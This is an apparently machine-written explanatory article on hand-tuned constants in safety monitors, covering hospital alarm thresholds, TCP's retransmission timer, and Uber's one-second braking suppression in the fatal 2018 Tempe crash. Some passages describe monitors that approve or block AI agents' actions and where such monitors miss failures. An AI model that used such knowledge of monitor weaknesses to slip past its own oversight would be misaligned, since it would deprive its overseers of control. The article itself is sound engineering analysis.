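# Empirically chosen constants in safety monitors

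## What scaling constants do in a safety monitor, and why they are set by trial

A safety monitor is a device or program that watches another system and raises an alarm or intervenes when its readings suggest that harm is near. Examples include smoke detectors, bedside machines that beep when a patient's blood oxygen falls, and programs that check an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them. Almost all of them compare a number with a threshold and act when the number crosses it.

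A safety monitor's formula usually contains constants, such as a waiting time or a weight on the newest reading. A few of these are calculated, but many are values that somebody tried and kept because they worked well enough. Engineers have built plenty of dependable equipment this way. However, a value that worked for one population, noise level or make of equipment may fail for another, and the formula doesn't show which conditions the value came from.

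### The parts of a monitor

A monitor takes a measurement, folds it into a running score, compares the score with a threshold and, if the score is over, sets off a response. A common running score is a weighted average:

new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × latest measurement

A safety monitor's scaling constants are the fixed numbers that multiply, discount or delay what it measures. One is the smoothing weight a, which lies between 0 and 1. A reading from n steps back counts (1 − a)ⁿ times as much as the newest one, so a also sets how fast old evidence decays. The designer must also pick the alarm threshold, and may add a waiting time so that the alarm sounds only if the score stays over the threshold for some seconds. The monitor may also use a safety multiplier, which inflates the measurement in case the sensor reads low.

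"Delay coefficient" is a convenient but nonstandard name for a scaling constant that sets how long a monitor waits or how strongly a measured delay counts. Emerson, which sells industrial control systems, gives the example of a pump that causes a surge in flow every time it starts. The surge trips a high-flow alarm, which clears once the surge is over. A timer can prevent this by delaying the alarm for as long as a surge usually lasts. If that is five seconds, the delay coefficient is five seconds. The value depends on the pump and its pipes, so another pump would need a different one. InTech's *Applying Alarm Management* (2019) lists this "on-delay" among the ordinary parts of a basic industrial alarm, and ISA (2024), the automation engineers' society, notes that delay times may be specific to each control system.

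Monitors for learned software have the same structure. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) describes a monitor for a neural network that picks the picture quality of streamed video. At each step, the monitor computes the mean and spread of the ten most recent network speeds. It passes the last k of these pairs to a classifier, which labels them as familiar or unfamiliar compared with the training data. After three unfamiliar labels in a row, a simple, well-tried rule takes over from the network. The ten, the k and the three are all delay coefficients. The researchers set k to 5 for recordings from real mobile networks and 30 for synthetic data, because they observed that the latter needed a longer window. They attributed this to the synthetic data's high variance, but they chose the value 30 by looking at results. They write that where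 to set the threshold for handing over is "an empirical question".

### False alarms, misses and delay

A monitor can raise a false alarm, miss a real problem, or detect one late. The detection delay is the time from the start of a problem to the alarm, and past some point a late alarm is useless. *Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026), on radio sensing of movements, scores an alarm as a miss if it arrives after a deadline or after the event has ended.

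The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless moments (or harmless runs) in which the monitor raises an alarm. A small rate can still produce many false alarms if the monitor decides often. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) gives the example of a detector that decides once every 30 seconds, or about 2,880 times a day. A false-alarm rate of 1% would mean roughly 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% would mean about three.

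Changing any one constant tends to change all of these errors. Suppose a measurement hovers around 0 in normal operation and jumps to 1 when something breaks, with the threshold at 0.5. With a smoothing weight of 0.2, the score crosses the threshold on the fourth reading after the jump. Halving the weight to 0.1 shrinks independent random noise in the score by nearly a third, so false alarms become rarer, but the alarm then comes on the seventh reading. If the fault lasts only five readings, the score peaks at 0.41 and the monitor misses it. The designer could lower the threshold to 0.34 to restore the original speed. But relative to the size of the noise, the threshold would then be about as far above 0 as it was at the start, so most of the reduction in false alarms would be lost.

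Hospitals have measured part of this trade-off at scale. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen saturation of the blood from light passed through a finger, and its alarm has two obvious constants, the saturation limit and the delay before the alarm sounds. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* draws on 94,575 hours of recordings from 3,430 patients to predict the number of low-oxygen alarms per patient per day at each pair of settings:

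| Delay before alarm | Limit 81% | Limit 83% | Limit 85% | Limit 87% | Limit 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 12.3 | 28.8 |
| 30 seconds | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 22.8 |
| 40 seconds | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 17.5 |

At a limit of 85%, doubling the delay from 20 to 40 seconds removes 44% of the alarms. Raising the limit from 85% to 89% multiplies the number of alarms by six. On a ward of 30 patients, the settings at the two opposite corners of the table produce 18 and 864 alarms a day.

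How much a delay reduces alarms depends on where the monitor is used. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that a 14-second delay halved the false alarms in one intensive care unit, while a 5-second delay would have cut alarm signals by 49% in trauma resuscitation rooms. The two figures don't count quite the same alarms, but the difference between 14 and 5 seconds is large enough to be a reason not to copy a delay from one room to another.

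Alarm logs show how many past alarms a longer delay would have removed, but the harm from waiting is much harder to measure. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that ten more seconds of delay might remove 42% of low-oxygen alarms and 55% of slow-heartbeat alarms, but acknowledges that the data do not show which of those patients would have recovered unaided and which would have got worse. A designer who tunes the delay using only alarm logs therefore leaves out the possible harm to patients.

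### Calibrated and derived constants

In principle, a designer can calculate the threshold for sounding an alarm. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) does so by assigning a loss to each kind of error. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a collision without warning has a loss of 10, and p is the probability of a collision given the car's present position and speed. The expected loss is 1 − p if the alarm sounds and 10p if it stays silent, so sounding it is the better choice whenever p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

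That 1/11 is a derived constant, meaning that it is calculated from stated assumptions, and anyone who disputes it can point to the assumption they reject. A calibrated constant is chosen because it gave good results on data or in experience. The pump's five seconds and the video monitor's 30 are calibrated. Many constants combine the two methods. For example, a plant may derive its false-alarm budget from how many interruptions its operators can handle, then find the threshold that meets the budget by running the detector on normal data.

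The derivation for the car needs p, and it needs agreement on the ten. Designers often have neither.

### Why designers calibrate

Serious harm is usually too rare for anyone to estimate its probability from records. If a system completes n independent runs without an accident, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million runs without an accident. A working monitor also limits the evidence, because when it blocks an action, nobody learns whether the action would have done damage. In *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*, Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026) point out that outcomes are observable only for the actions that went ahead under their own monitor, which approves or refuses changes that AI agents propose to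 a mobile phone network.

So designers tune on the failures they can collect or manufacture, which creates other problems. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tuned thresholds for 24 monitors of image classifiers, using a standard accuracy measure called F1. In 116 of 864 runs, the procedure picked a threshold so low that the monitor rejected every image. They blame the imbalance between correct and incorrect predictions in the tuning data, and rebalancing the data or changing the measure eased the problem. A second problem is harder to fix, because thresholds did best when the tuning data included the threat later used in the test, and a designer guarding against unforeseen threats doesn't have that data. Adding a pool of other, generic threats did not make up for its absence.

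Often there is no usable model of the process either. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simulated car that learns to merge into traffic while the traffic keeps changing character. The monitor forecasts how large the next change will be and divides it by the learner's "capacity", the size of change it can safely absorb. When the ratio ρ exceeds 1, the monitor tightens its limit on acceptable risk:

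tightened limit = normal limit − λ × (ρ − 1)

If the forecast change is one and a half times the capacity, the limit drops by half of λ. A theory of how neural networks adapt might supply the capacity, but Tomashevskiy does not claim to have one and instead uses a quantile of the changes from which the learner recovered in earlier runs. (The paper calls this quantile "conservative" in one place and "high" in another, although by its own account a lower quantile is more cautious.) The scaling constant λ comes from validation runs, which are trial runs for choosing settings, and the list of parameters gives it as "validation-selected" instead of a number. The paper shows mathematically that, if the environment responds smoothly to change, the risk of a violation grows at most in proportion to the size of the change. This supports tightening the limit but does not determine by how much. In one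 simulator, the full method as tuned cut the rate of safety violations in the thousand steps after a change from 6.9% to 4.4%, averaged over ten training runs. This result is for the whole mechanism, of which λ is only one part.

The choice of a constant also depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed dangers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts a system that takes over a fighter aircraft to prevent a crash with the sensor on a lift door. The aircraft system must almost never act needlessly, because an interruption can ruin a mission, while false alarms are tolerable in the lift door because people can take the stairs. Other cases are less clear-cut. In aviation security, CREATE (2022), a risk-research centre at the University of Southern California, calls the acceptable trade-off between the two errors "an inherently subjective value judgment".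 Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal how they weigh benefits against harms, or unaware that they are doing it. Reasonable people can also disagree widely about where to set a limit. The gynaecological unit's alarm for a slow heartbeat went off at 40 beats per minute, and the analysis considered lowering that to 35 to reduce the number of alarms, although anaesthesiologists in a survey had put the sensible limit, on average, at 48.

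Researchers can compare monitors by averaging performance over all possible thresholds, as Dang and colleagues point out, but a hospital or factory has to choose one before it can switch a monitor on. In *Vital sign monitoring with continuous pulse oximetry and wireless clinical notification*, a pilot trial on two surgical wards, the team chose an oxygen limit of 90% based on clinical grounds and the vendors' feedback, and a 30-second delay to reduce false alarms. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a more deliberate search, in which staff changed limits and delays in successive cycles of 30 patient-days each. Each cycle was long enough to count alarms but far too short to detect a change in rare harm.

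The phone-network monitor of Liu and colleagues shows what a starting guess looks like written down. Its risk score adds up four quantities, each between 0 and 1:

risk = 0.3 × riskiness of the action + 0.3 × staleness + 0.2 × conflict with other requests + 0.2 × load on the equipment

Staleness is the age of the agent's snapshot of the network, divided by 30 seconds for energy-saving actions and by 10 seconds for actions that protect service quality. The divisor is a delay coefficient, since it sets how much each second of delay counts. For example, an energy-saving action of medium riskiness (0.5) with a six-second-old snapshot, no conflicts and equipment at 20% load scores 0.15 + 0.06 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.25, which is under the 0.30 limit for approval without further evidence. With a divisor of 10 it would score 0.37, and the monitor would hold it back. The paper describes the weights and thresholds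 as "hand-set defaults" fixed before evaluation, so they are calibrated by judgment rather than data. It later replaces one of these defaults, a tolerance of 0.15 for disagreement between the agent's estimate of risk and the monitor's own, with a value computed from validation runs. The usual way to find out which other defaults are worth computing from data is sensitivity analysis, the planned variation of constants to see how much the results change.

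### A constant with hidden units

Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, used one monitor design on two simulated robots, a vehicle steering through a narrow passage and an arm picking up kitchenware. They trained five copies of each robot's control policy and measured the variance in the next action across the copies. The robot stops and asks for help when this variance exceeds a threshold. They tuned the threshold by hand to minimize errors, and the vehicle's value, 2.5, was about 143 times the arm's, 0.0175.

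Both numbers depend on the units of the robot's action. The vehicle's action is a turning rate between −2 and 2, while the arm's is a set of seven commands, each between −1 and 1. Variance is measured in the square of the action's units, so doubling the action's range quadruples the variance even if the uncertainty is the same relative to the range. If the arm's variance is an average over its seven commands, it can't get much above 1. An arm monitor that used the vehicle's value of 2.5 would then never go off, and it would look the same as a working monitor that had detected no problems.

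Correcting for the command ranges reduces the difference between the two thresholds by only a factor of four. Measured as a standard deviation relative to the largest allowed command, the vehicle's threshold is 0.79 and the arm's is 0.13, so the vehicle's is still six times as large. The remaining difference presumably reflects how much the five copies disagree during normal operation. That depends on the task and the training, and a designer can find it out only by running the robots.

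Tuning each threshold separately didn't make the disagreement monitor reliable either. In tests by Jeong and colleagues, who used it as the baseline to beat, it caught only about 9% of failed runs on the vehicle. On the arm, it caught 84% of failed runs but also stopped nearly half of the runs that would have succeeded.

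## The internet's retransmission timer: a delay multiplier partly replaced by theory

Computers on the internet send data in packets, and the network sometimes drops a packet without notifying either computer. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which carries much of the world's web, email and file traffic, the receiver acknowledges the data that arrives, and the sender keeps a copy of each packet until it is acknowledged. If no acknowledgement comes, the sender can't tell whether the packet was lost, the acknowledgement was lost, or one of them is delayed in a queue and about to arrive.

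The sender therefore runs a timer, which works as a safety monitor. When the sender has waited longer than a threshold, the retransmission timeout, it sends the packet again. A false alarm produces a needless second copy, or "spurious retransmission", which adds traffic to a network that may already be overloaded. A timeout that is too long delays the detection of real losses, and the connection may stand idle in the meantime. Neither error injures anyone, but engineers have publicly debated this monitor's constants for more than forty years, so the origin of each one is unusually easy to trace.

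A sensible timeout depends on the round-trip time, which is the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. That time can be under 0.1 milliseconds (ms) between neighbouring machines and 100 ms or more over long distances. It also changes from moment to moment as queues grow and shrink.

### The 1981 rule and the collapse of 1986

The protocol's original specification, RFC Editor's *Transmission Control Protocol* (1981), also known as RFC 793, gives this procedure:

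smoothed time = α × old smoothed time + (1 − α) × latest round trip

timeout = β × smoothed time, but no less than 1 second and no more than 1 minute

The specification suggests 0.8 to 0.9 for α and 1.3 to 2.0 for β, which it calls a "delay variance factor". With β at 2, the sender waits for twice the recent average round-trip time before retransmitting. The specification presents the procedure as an example, puts "e.g." before every value, and does not derive any of them.

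In October 1986, throughput between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40, in the first of a series of "congestion collapses". Jacobson and Karels (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, traced much of the trouble to the software at the ends of the connections. Senders started by sending a whole batch of packets at once onto links too slow to carry them. As queues grew, acknowledgements came back later, and timers expired for packets that were delayed but not lost. Senders then retransmitted those packets, which made the queues longer. In one recording of a connection starting up this way, the sender transmitted almost everything at least twice and some of the data five times, and only 35% of the available capacity carried useful data.

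Jacobson and Karels added seven new algorithms to the Berkeley version of Unix, including a better timer, so the improvement that followed does not show how much the timer alone helped.

### What a filling queue does to a fixed multiplier

"Congestion Avoidance and Control" argued that the old rule's multiplier of 2 can adapt to loads of at most 30%, because delay and its variation both grow steeply as a network fills up, as they do in a textbook queue.

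Suppose that packets reach a link at random moments, that transmission times are also random, with average s, and that the link is busy for a fraction ρ of the time. A new packet has to wait for the packets ahead of it and then for its own transmission. If there are N packets ahead on average, its average time at the link is T = s × (N + 1). But N is also the arrival rate multiplied by T, just as the number of people in a shop is the rate at which they enter multiplied by how long they stay. Since the arrival rate multiplied by s is ρ, this gives T = s + ρT, or

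T = s / (1 − ρ)

The average time at the link is twice s at 50% load, four times s at 75%, and ten times s at 90%. In the standard version of this model, where transmission times are exponentially distributed, the standard deviation of the time at the link equals the average at every load.

A round trip also includes travel time, which hardly varies. Doubling the average round trip doubles the travel time too, so the old rule leaves plenty of slack when the queue is short and too little when the queue makes up most of the trip. The table shows this for a path with 100 ms of travel time and an s of 50 ms. Its last column uses the kind of rule Jacobson and Karels proposed instead, which adds to the average a multiple of the mean deviation (the average distance between a measurement and the mean).

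| Load | Average round trip | Late if the timeout is 2 × average | Late if it is average + 4 × mean deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 171 ms | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 200 ms | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| 75% | 300 ms | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 600 ms | 11.1% | 1.9% |

With the new rule, the allowance grows in step with the variation, so the false-alarm rate is the same at every load.

These figures overstate how well both rules perform, because they assume that the sender's averages are up to date. If the load jumps from 30% to 75%, the old timeout is still 343 ms at first, and about 30% of acknowledgements arrive after it expires. The new timeout is initially too short for 24% of them, but it adjusts faster.

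Jacobson and Karels don't show how they arrived at the 30% figure, but it fits the formula 1/(1 − ρ)², which reaches 2 at a load ρ of 29%. The same formula gives 16 at 75% load, which matches the sixteenfold variation in round-trip times they say to expect there. Queueing theory therefore supports their diagnosis well, but the 30% is better read as a rough guide than as a limit, since nothing special happens at that load in this model.

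### The new rule, step by step

The internet's standards soon made the new method compulsory, as the text in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Retransmission Timeout Calculation* records. Paxson, Allman and colleagues (2011), in *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer*, also known as RFC 6298, set it out as follows:

1. Before any measurement, the timeout is 1 second.
2. After the first round trip R, the smoothed mean is R and the smoothed deviation is R/2.
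3. After each later round trip R′, the sender updates the deviation to 3/4 of its old value plus 1/4 of the gap between R′ and the old mean. It then updates the mean to 7/8 of its old value plus 1/8 of R′.
4. The timeout is the mean plus 4 times the deviation. If the result is under 1 second, the sender rounds it up to 1 second.
5. If the timer expires, the sender retransmits and doubles the timeout.

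Suppose the first three round trips take 100, 180 and 100 ms. After the first, the mean is 100 ms and the deviation is 50 ms, so the formula gives a timeout of 100 + 4 × 50 = 300 ms. The second trip differs from the mean by 80 ms. The deviation becomes 37.5 + 20 = 57.5 ms, the mean becomes 87.5 + 22.5 = 110 ms, and the timeout rises to 340 ms. The third trip differs from the new mean by only 10 ms, and the timeout falls to 291 ms. The 1981 formula, with α at 0.9 and β at 2, would have given timeouts of 200, 216 and 214 ms.

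The new timeout reacts more strongly because the weight of 1/4 and the multiplier of 4 cancel out. When a packet is late, the timeout immediately rises by about as much as the packet was late, minus the deviation the sender had already allowed for.

However, all three results are below the standard's 1-second minimum, so a sender that follows the standard exactly waits 1 second each time.

### Which numbers theory supplied

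The form of the formula comes from theory, in particular the idea of adding a multiple of the measured deviation, but the individual numbers have more mixed origins.

Jacobson (1988), in the original *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, multiplied the deviation by 2. In later use on slow dial-up lines, timers went off needlessly as connections started up. In the revised paper, Jacobson and Karels explain the failure with a worst case. A new connection doubles the number of packets in flight on every round trip. On a slow line nearly all the delay comes from packets queueing behind each other, so each round trip takes twice as long as the one before. If the latest trip took R, the previous one took R/2, the change between them is R/2, and the next trip will take 2R. A multiplier of 2 gives a timeout of R + 2 × R/2 = 2R, which expires just as the acknowledgement is due. A multiplier of 4 gives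 3R, which is enough.

That argument rules out a multiplier of 2 but doesn't single out 4, since 3 would give 2.5R and also pass. Four is convenient because the program can store the deviation already multiplied by four and add it directly. The argument also treats the deviation as equal to the latest change, whereas the real timer smooths it. If the first three trips take R, 2R and 4R, the standard's formula gives a timeout of about 3.6R after the second trip, which is too short for the third. Real senders have some extra time because they restart the timer whenever an acknowledgement of new data arrives.

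The weights have less theoretical basis. Jacobson and Karels give 0.1 to 0.2 as typical for the mean and advise studying the raw data at length before choosing. They picked 1/8 because it is close to the 0.1 implied by the 1981 specification and because computers can divide by eight with very little computation. They gave the deviation a larger weight, 1/4, so that the timeout would rise quickly and fall slowly, as Mills (1983) had suggested in *Internet Delay Experiments* after measuring delays on the early internet. These weights also suited the Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, which allowed eight packets in transit between two gateways. For a network with 256 packets in flight, they thought 1/16 might be a better weight for the mean. Paxson and colleagues kept 1/8 and 1/4, but they warn that the sender may discount older measurements too quickly if it takes several per round trip, and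 they call the method for changing the weights an open research question.

The timer's one-second minimum is a convention with some evidence behind it. Early systems' clocks were too coarse to time anything much shorter, and Paxson and colleagues kept the minimum as a precaution against false alarms. They add that later research may show that a smaller minimum is acceptable or better.

The starting timeout, by contrast, is clearly calibrated. *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer* (Paxson and Allman, 2000), the previous version of the standard, set it to 3 seconds. The 2011 version cut it to 1 second after a large study found that more than 97.5% of connections had round trips shorter than that. It also reports a check of the new value on eight sets of recordings from four places. In most of them, fewer than 0.1% of connections would have sent a needless copy, but on a university's wireless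 network about 1.1% would have.

### A test on recorded traffic

Allman and Paxson, in *On Estimating End-to-End Network Path Properties* (1999), tested the constants on traffic recorded in 1995 between 31 computers around the world. They replayed 14,433 transfers of 100 kilobytes each and worked out when each version of the timer would have gone off. Because they had recordings from both ends, they could tell whether the network had lost the packet. They measured the share of timeouts that were needless, averaged over connections, and how many round-trip times the sender waited before resending a lost packet.

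| Version of the timer | Needless timeouts | Average wait, in round trips |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights and multiplier, 1-second floor | 0.63% | 8.4 |
| Same, 500 ms floor | 1.02% | 4.8 |
| Same, 250 ms floor | 2.27% | 3.5 |
| Same, no floor | 4.71% | 3.1 |
| No floor, weights 1/80 and 1/40 | 3.97% | 3.9 |
| No floor, weights 1/2 and 1/4 | 7.27% | 3.0 |
| No floor, multiplier 2 | 13.64% | 2.5 |
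| No floor, multiplier 8 | 1.52% | 4.4 |

Removing the floor made needless timeouts more than seven times as common, while making both weights ten times smaller had little effect. Even a timer set from the first round trip and never updated had only 2.93% needless timeouts. The weights mattered only when they were much larger. A timer that used only the latest measurement had nearly 20% needless timeouts.

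So the weights, whose exact values had the most thought behind them, had little influence. The minimum timeout, which was left over from coarse clocks, mattered a great deal. The multiplier mattered about as much, though theory had at least narrowed down its value.

Allman and Paxson found no clearly best value for either the floor or the multiplier. Every gain in speed brought some false alarms. When an acknowledgement came too late, the extra wait it needed, relative to the deviation, ranged over several orders of magnitude, so no single multiplier could catch most of the remaining cases without making the timer much slower. The adaptive formula still helped considerably. A fixed timeout of 1 second had about the same average wait as the standard timer with its one-second floor, but caused ten times as many needless timeouts.

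Allman and Paxson acknowledge that replaying recordings can show that resending a packet was the right decision, but not whether a copy sent earlier would have been lost to the same congestion as the original.

### A floor of 2,000 round trips

Linux uses a minimum retransmission timeout of 200 ms instead of the standard's 1 second. When Linux developers discussed making the minimum adjustable in 2007, one of them was not sure why Linux departed from the standard. Jones (2007), in *make _minimum_ TCP retransmission timeout configurable*, replied that keeping 200 ms was, if nothing else, a matter of "least surprise", since it was the current value.

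The formula's weights and multiplier are ratios, so they work the same way at any speed, but the floor is a fixed amount of time. A floor of 200 ms equals two round trips on a long-distance connection with a round trip of 100 ms, and about 2,000 in a data centre, where a round trip takes about 0.1 ms.

*Safe and Effective Fine-grained TCP Retransmissions for Datacenter Communication* (Vasudevan, Phanishayee and colleagues, 2009) measured how much waiting for the timer can slow a transfer, using a test that imitated a storage system that spreads each file over many servers. One client asked all the servers at once for their parts of a 1-megabyte block, and it could not ask for the next block until every part had arrived. The replies all went through one port of a network switch and overflowed its small memory, so the switch dropped packets. TCP can often detect a lost packet quickly when later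 packets get through, but a server that loses everything it has just sent must wait for the timer. With 47 servers, the client received data at 3% of the network's capacity.

Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same figure. A megabyte takes about 8 ms to cross a one-gigabit-per-second link. If one server in the group waits out a 200 ms timeout, the link carries data for 8 ms of every 208 ms, or about 4% of the time.

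Lowering the floor helped, but the computer's clock limited how short the timeout could be. Linux measured round trips in units of 1 ms at best, so the smallest possible mean and deviation were each 1 ms, and the formula could not go below 1 + 4 × 1 = 5 ms. With a floor of 5 ms, throughput recovered to between 70% and 80% of capacity. Vasudevan and colleagues then rewrote the timer to work in microseconds and effectively removed the floor, which restored full throughput with all 47 servers while keeping the constants from the 1980s. The formula gave timeouts of 1 to 3 ms, because round trips lengthened to about 0.4 ms on average under the heavy load.

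In simulations of a network ten times as fast with 1,024 servers or more, the network still lost up to half its throughput even with no minimum timeout. Many servers timed out together, doubled their timeouts together, and collided again when they resent. Adding a random extra wait of up to half the timeout solved this in simulation. That fraction is a new hand-picked constant, and Vasudevan and colleagues had not tested how the added wait would affect long-distance traffic.

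### The objection, and current practice

Removing the floor risks needless retransmissions on ordinary long-distance paths, where delays can jump without warning. Allman and Paxson had found the floor to be the main protection against them, and the same computer often serves both long-distance and data-center connections. Vasudevan and colleagues reply that a needless timeout now does much less harm than in 1986, because a sender whose timer goes off cuts its sending rate sharply and so doesn't add traffic to an overloaded network. Allman and Paxson had similarly noted that a needless timeout mainly harms the connection that suffers it. Linux had also gained a method for recognizing needless timeouts and undoing part of the slowdown.

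To test this, Vasudevan and colleagues ran two servers that shared popular files over the public internet for three days, one with the 200 ms floor and the other with a floor of 0.2 ms. Each handled about 70,000 connections and uploaded more than 30 gigabytes, and the two distributions of connection speeds were almost identical. This is good evidence for large file transfers but weaker evidence for short exchanges, where a single needless timeout can take up much of the connection's duration. The test also compared speeds rather than needless retransmissions.

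Another constant depended on the 200 ms floor. To save traffic, a receiver that gets a single packet may delay its acknowledgement in case another packet follows. Linux set this delay to 40 ms, safely below the floor. A sender with a 1 ms timeout resends the packet before the delayed acknowledgement arrives, even though the packet was received. In tests with more than eight servers, this reduced throughput by 100 to 200 megabits per second on a gigabit link. Shortening the delay to 0.2 ms recovered most of the lost throughput, but it requires changing the receiving machines as well as the senders.

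Linux developers have since made the floor easier to change but kept the default. Yang (2024) added a system-wide setting for it in the Linux patch *tcp*, and Xing (2025) proposed letting a program choose the floor for a single connection in a later *tcp* patch. In *A Brief Look at Tuning TCP Retransmission Behaviour*, a guide for Google's cloud customers with measurements from around October 2024, Hogan and Jones still found a default of 200 ms. For applications that exchange short requests and replies, they recommend 50 ms, which stays above the 40 ms acknowledgement wait. They say customers on Linux 6.11 and later can go as low as 5 ms if both ends support the new setting, because it also shortens the acknowledgement wait. Google has used 5 ms internally for a long time.

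Even then, a lower floor doesn't always speed up recovery. Each failed attempt doubles the timeout, and a timer that starts at 5 ms can have doubled many times before an interruption ends. Hogan and Jones calculated that a 1.3-second interruption would leave a connection idle for about 2.6 seconds with a 5 ms floor, compared with 1.4 seconds with the default of 200 ms.

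## Uber's one-second braking delay and the Tempe crash of 2018

Uber's self-driving test cars also used a fixed delay to guard against false alarms. When the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

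### Action suppression

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. The software limited its own braking to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road. It also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. An emergency meant a situation in which avoiding a collision would require exceeding one of these limits. The software then followed three steps:

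1. For one second it suppressed braking, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression". No alert sounded when it began.
2. If braking within the limits could prevent a collision after that second, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

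Together, the one-second delay and the ban on braking only to lessen a crash ruled out more braking than either did alone. Suppose the car is travelling at 45 mph, or 20 metres per second, and detects a stationary obstacle 25 metres ahead. Stopping in time requires braking at about 8 m/s², so this is an emergency. One second later the obstacle is 5 metres away, and stopping would require more than 40 m/s², far beyond any ordinary car's brakes. The software could therefore brake hard only if the hazard had at least partly cleared during that second. If a real obstacle stayed in the way, only the operator could prevent the crash.

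### The last 5.6 seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification changes between vehicle and unknown object several times |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
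| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle again, fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Suppression ends; the alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not detect that the object was steadily crossing the road. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* records that Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

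*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) presents the crash as a badly handled trade-off between accuracy and speed, because the software didn't resolve conflicting sensor information in time to brake. That describes the first 4.4 seconds well. But in the last 1.2 seconds before impact, the software was correctly predicting a collision, and it delayed braking for one of those seconds.

### What one second costs

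A car travels its speed multiplied by the delay before it starts to brake. At 45 mph, a one-second delay uses up 20 metres. If b is the deceleration, the total distance needed to stop is

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2b)

A car braking at 7 m/s² from 45 mph stops in 29 metres without the one-second delay and 49 metres with it. From 25 mph, it stops in 9 metres without the delay and 20 metres with it.

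The harm from the delay also depends on how much warning the car has. The table gives the speed at which the car would hit a stationary obstacle, first without the delay and then with it. The car is assumed to brake at a constant 7 m/s² once it starts braking, even if that would only make the crash less severe.

| Initial speed | Distance covered in one second | 1.2 seconds' warning | 2 seconds' warning | 3 seconds' warning |
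|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 11 m | stops / 22 mph | stops / stops | stops / stops |
| 35 mph | 16 m | stops / 32 mph | stops / 11 mph | stops / stops |
| 45 mph | 20 m | 18 mph / 42 mph | stops / 25 mph | stops / stops |

With three seconds' warning, the delay does no harm at any of these speeds. With two seconds, it is harmless at 25 mph, but at 45 mph it turns a safe stop into a 25 mph collision. With 1.2 seconds, it removes most of the benefit of braking at every speed.

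A designer could let the car delay braking only while it still had time to spare. Uber's rule did the opposite, because it applied the delay only in emergencies, which it defined as cases where the car already could not avoid the collision within its limits.

### The assumption of an attentive operator

The delay was acceptable only if the operator was ready to brake. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in an emergency. Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal, but the software used the same delay whether or not they were doing so.

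Even an attentive operator would have gained little from the one-second delay. When suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, judging by its recorded speeds. According to police tests, it could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road, so it needed about 21 metres to stop. Someone who first noticed the danger at that moment would have had less than a tenth of a second to react. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, but that was because the operator could have seen Herzberg before the delay began.

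The operator also had to judge whether a collision was truly imminent, since Uber did not want interventions for mere software errors. This was the same judgment that the software was using the second to make, and nobody had told the operator that it was in doubt. (IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes an alert during the suppression period, but according to the NTSB it came only at the end.)

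The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before impact. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), she also believed that an automatic braking system was active. Volvo's own system could brake for pedestrians, but Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize between conflicting commands.

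### The case for waiting

Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. METRO Magazine reported in 2018 that Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control for a similar reason, to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior".

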